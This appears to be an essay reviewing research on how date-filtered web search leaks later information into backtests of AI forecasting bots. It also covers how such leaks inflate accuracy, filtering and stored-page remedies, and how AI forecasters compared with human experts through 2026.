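Habryka's updated page showed that Google's date filter can leak, but a few hand-picked searches can't show how often it does. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each question, ran the queries on Google with results limited to pages from before the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They then did the same on DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

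This produced more than 73,000 pages, so the researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, score each page for leakage from 0 to 4. Their instructions use the example question of whether two countries will ratify a treaty by 2024. A copyright notice dated 2024 scores 0 because, although it is later information, it is irrelevant to the question. A report that one country's parliament took up a ratification bill in 2023 scores 3, and a page that reveals the answer scores 4.

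| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| later information on the topic (score 1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| a weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| major evidence about the outcome (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| the answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also labelled 134 of the pages. The model's score matched theirs on 76% of these, counting 0 and 1 as equal, and most of its errors were off by one level. That is accurate enough for judging a single page, but a question counts as leaked if just one of its 100 or so pages gets a high score, so even rare errors can affect many questions. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, at random, about 39% of questions would have at least one false 4. The 134 pages are too few to rule out that error rate, so the 41% and 55% are less certain than they look.

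The share of individual pages with later information is more reliable, because an error rate of that size would hardly change it. The share was 33% on Google and 35% on DuckDuckGo. The Google share was about 46% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to be updated. CAIS ran its searches in 2024 on questions that had resolved within the past year, so the 2025 figure is probably the best guide to its test. The audit also counted all information from after a question's opening day as a leak. If CAIS chose later forecast dates, the bot could fairly have used some of that information.

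### Four ways later information gets through

El Lahib and colleagues found four main mechanisms of leakage. The first is that a page published before the cutoff date can be updated after it. For example, one question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff of November 2021. The search returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but that its publisher had kept up to date through 2023.

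For the same question, the search also returned a 2016 article. Its text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer.

The third way a page can leak the answer is by not mentioning an event. For the question of whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened. The researchers never scored such pages above 3, because an omission doesn't prove that the event didn't happen.

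Finally, a page can carry a false date. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. FiveThirtyNine's program checked update tags, so a page with a wrong tag could pass the check.

### How much leaked pages improve a forecast

El Lahib and colleagues then tested whether gpt-oss-120b would use leaked information. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model forecast each question several times with different groups of pages.

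| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, major evidence or the answer | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With pages that didn't leak the answer, the model did no better than with no pages at all, and hardly better than always saying 50%. With pages that strongly leaked the answer, its score fell to 0.108 (lower is better).

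The median score of 0.014 is close to zero, as one might expect from a model that has read the answer, and corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of about 88%. A few confident mistakes probably explain why the mean is higher. If the model scored 0.014 on nine questions out of ten and 0.95 on the tenth, its mean would be 0.108. The prompt may have contributed to such mistakes, because it included a statement that the conditions for a Yes had not yet been met and a warning that some pages might have ambiguous dates.

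The experiment doesn't measure how much leakage improves an ordinary backtest. The researchers used only questions whose answers had leaked, which by their count were 41% of the questions they searched on Google. They also gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas a bot would normally find a few such pages among many others and might overlook or distrust them. Finally, they didn't apply a leakage filter.

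The choice of questions may also have made the clean forecasts look worse. Events that happen get more web coverage than events that don't, so questions with leaked answers probably include many surprises. The prompt included an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, which generally helps but makes forecasts worse on a set like this.

The model that scored the pages had access to each question's outcome. If it sometimes misclassified an accurate old prediction as later news, the "leaking" group would include legitimate pages that happened to predict the right outcome, and these would improve the forecasts without any leak. This is unlikely to explain all of the fall from 0.242 to 0.108, but it could explain part of it.

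### Search with a leakage filter

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested what leakage remains after filtering. It used 300 multiple-choice questions that resolved between March and September 2026, each with a cutoff the day before it resolved. The search service Tavily applied the date limit. A second language model then checked every result and discarded anything that mentioned events after the cutoff, including scheduled events and speculation, along with any doubtful cases. This model was not given the question or the answer, so it couldn't favour pages that pointed to the right outcome.

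The researchers took a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter. OpenAI's model GPT 6.1 Sol found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the model had judged clean. The leak rate among those judged clean is therefore probably below 0.3%, so the total rate is unlikely to be much above 1.7%.

That is far below the 33% of pages in the Google audit, but the filter explains only part of the difference. The two teams also used different search engines, and the pages in the newer test had at most a few months to pick up updates. The 1.37% rate is per result, and in a related experiment the filter left about seven results per forecast. If leaks are spread evenly, roughly one forecast in ten would include a leaked result, though often about something unrelated to the question.

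In that experiment, Ma and colleagues had four models answer the same questions without search, with date-limited search, and with date-limited search that was also filtered. Filtering lowered the models' scores by 12.65 to 16.35 points out of 100. Leaving out the filter could therefore raise a score more than switching from the worst to the best of the 27 model set-ups in the main test, which were 11 points apart.

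Not all of that gain comes from leaks. The filter removed nearly 60% of the results, including legitimate schedules and predictions, and it made mistakes, such as discarding a page from September 2025 as later than an April 2026 cutoff. Filtered search still beat no search by 10.65 to 18.56 points, whereas clean pages had not helped in the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues. The likely reason for the difference is that the filtered articles could be as recent as the day before a question resolved, when much more is known than on the day it opens.

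A date filter also fails when the question's recorded date is wrong. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the search cutoff was 7 June, but a race report dated 7 June named them. One set-up found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. Another, using the same model with a different setting, didn't search and got all three drivers wrong each time.

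### What this could mean for the 177 questions

Suppose that without leaks, FiveThirtyNine's Brier score would be 0.03 worse than the crowd's, the same margin as Halawi's earlier and more elaborate system. If a leaked page moves the bot from 50% to certainty in the right answer, its Brier score on that question falls from 0.25 to 0, which lowers its average over 177 questions by about 0.0014. Leaks like this on about 21 questions, or 12% of them, would close the gap.

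This assumes that the bot makes perfect use of each leak. With strongly leaking pages, the score fell from 0.242 to 0.108, an improvement of 0.134 per question. At that rate, it would take about 40 questions to close the gap.

The audit gives a rough idea of how many leaks to expect. At a rate of 41%, Google would return a page with the answer for 73 of the 177 questions. But the audit collected 100 pages for each question, and typically only two or three of them gave the answer. A bot that read ten of the 100 at random would find the answer for about a quarter of the 73 questions, or about 17. Pages with major evidence but not the answer would add to the leakage, and CAIS's checks on the articles would reduce it.

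These figures are too rough to show whether search leaks explain almost none of the margin or all of it. But they suggest that leaks were common enough that they could have affected the average.

### Testing on stored pages

El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or testing on stored copies of web pages, though they did not compare the two. If a researcher saves the pages before a question resolves, no publisher can add the outcome to them later.

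FutureSearch built such a test in 2025, called *Bench to the Future*. As El Lahib and colleagues describe it, the system sends the forecaster's query to today's Google, then returns only pages FutureSearch had already stored. This prevents leaks through updates, sidebars and false dates. But Google's current ranking still determines the order of the results, so ranking leakage remains possible, as FutureSearch acknowledges.

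A forecaster that searches only the stored collection, not the live web, avoids this too. Ma and colleagues cite FutureSim, a 2026 test that does this with news articles. But the forecaster can find only what someone saved.

Stored pages also don't prevent leakage from a model's training data. Autocast, a collection published by Zou and colleagues in 2022, controls dates well, but newer models have already learned many of the outcomes. Researchers therefore have to keep collecting new questions and pages as models' knowledge cutoffs advance.

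### Testing on the real future

Prospective tests prevent all of these kinds of leakage. One such test, ForecastBench, publishes a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the rest from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger each month.

In the first round of *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) put 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Halawi, who re-tested FiveThirtyNine, was one of the researchers. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.093, and the public's had 0.107. GPT-4o, given news articles, scored 0.119. The 95% confidence intervals for the public and GPT-4o overlap considerably, so they did about equally well. The superforecasters were clearly better than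 both.

In this test, GPT-4o's prompt also included the crowd's forecast for questions from markets and forecasting sites, which FiveThirtyNine's designers didn't give their bot. Karger and colleagues scored market questions that were still open against the crowd's latest forecast, so repeating the number in the prompt would have been a good strategy. GPT-4o scored 0.116 with the crowd's forecasts alone, so adding news articles didn't improve its score.

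ForecastBench used a different prompt and search system from FiveThirtyNine, so it didn't test the bot directly. But GPT-4o couldn't beat the public on ForecastBench even when it was given the crowd's forecasts, so it seems unlikely that FiveThirtyNine's simple set-up would make the model as accurate as an experienced crowd.

When CAIS announced FiveThirtyNine, Metaculus was already running its own prospective test, a tournament that began on 8 July 2024 and had more than 300 questions and $30,000 in prizes. Each question stayed open for 24 hours, and Metaculus hid all forecasts during that time so nobody could copy them. Ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 100 of the same questions for comparison.

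It is unclear whether CAIS accepted the invitation to enter its bot, but one of Metaculus's own entries was similar. That bot gave GPT-4o news from the search service Perplexity and used a single prompt. On 22 September it ranked 13th among the bots, or sixth after Metaculus gave less weight to closely related questions. It also made a mistake much like FiveThirtyNine's forecast about Kamala Harris. It gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic candidate for vice-president by 1 October, because its sources hadn't made clear that he was already the candidate.

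When the tournament ended, the Pros had beaten a team of the best bots by 11.3 points per question on Metaculus's scale, where 0 is a tie. The Pros are a tougher standard than the crowd, so this result doesn't directly contradict CAIS.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The Pros' lead over the best bots in the Metaculus tournament has since almost disappeared. Over the six seasons covered by *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), it grew to 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. The last two leads are too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten Pros, scored individually, still did better than every bot.

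In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly, humans took the first two places in spring and a bot came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer competition on 20 August.

ForecastBench shows a similar trend. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that the superforecasters and the newest systems have not answered any of the same questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters'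 predictions, but the objection is sound. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournament, where the Pros and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. By November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) considered the matter settled for ordinary forecasting questions, saying that AI now equals or beats the best humans on them.

None of this makes the 2024 result more credible, because the systems that now match top forecasters use much stronger models and more thorough research than FiveThirtyNine did. Their success also can't show whether GPT-4o saw the answers to 177 old questions. If anything, the later record counts against CAIS's claim. According to Astral Codex Ten, general-purpose models without special forecasting software were only approaching the crowd's accuracy in Metaculus's live comparison in May 2026. CAIS had reported that FiveThirtyNine, a simple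 bot running on a model two years older, was already level with the crowd.
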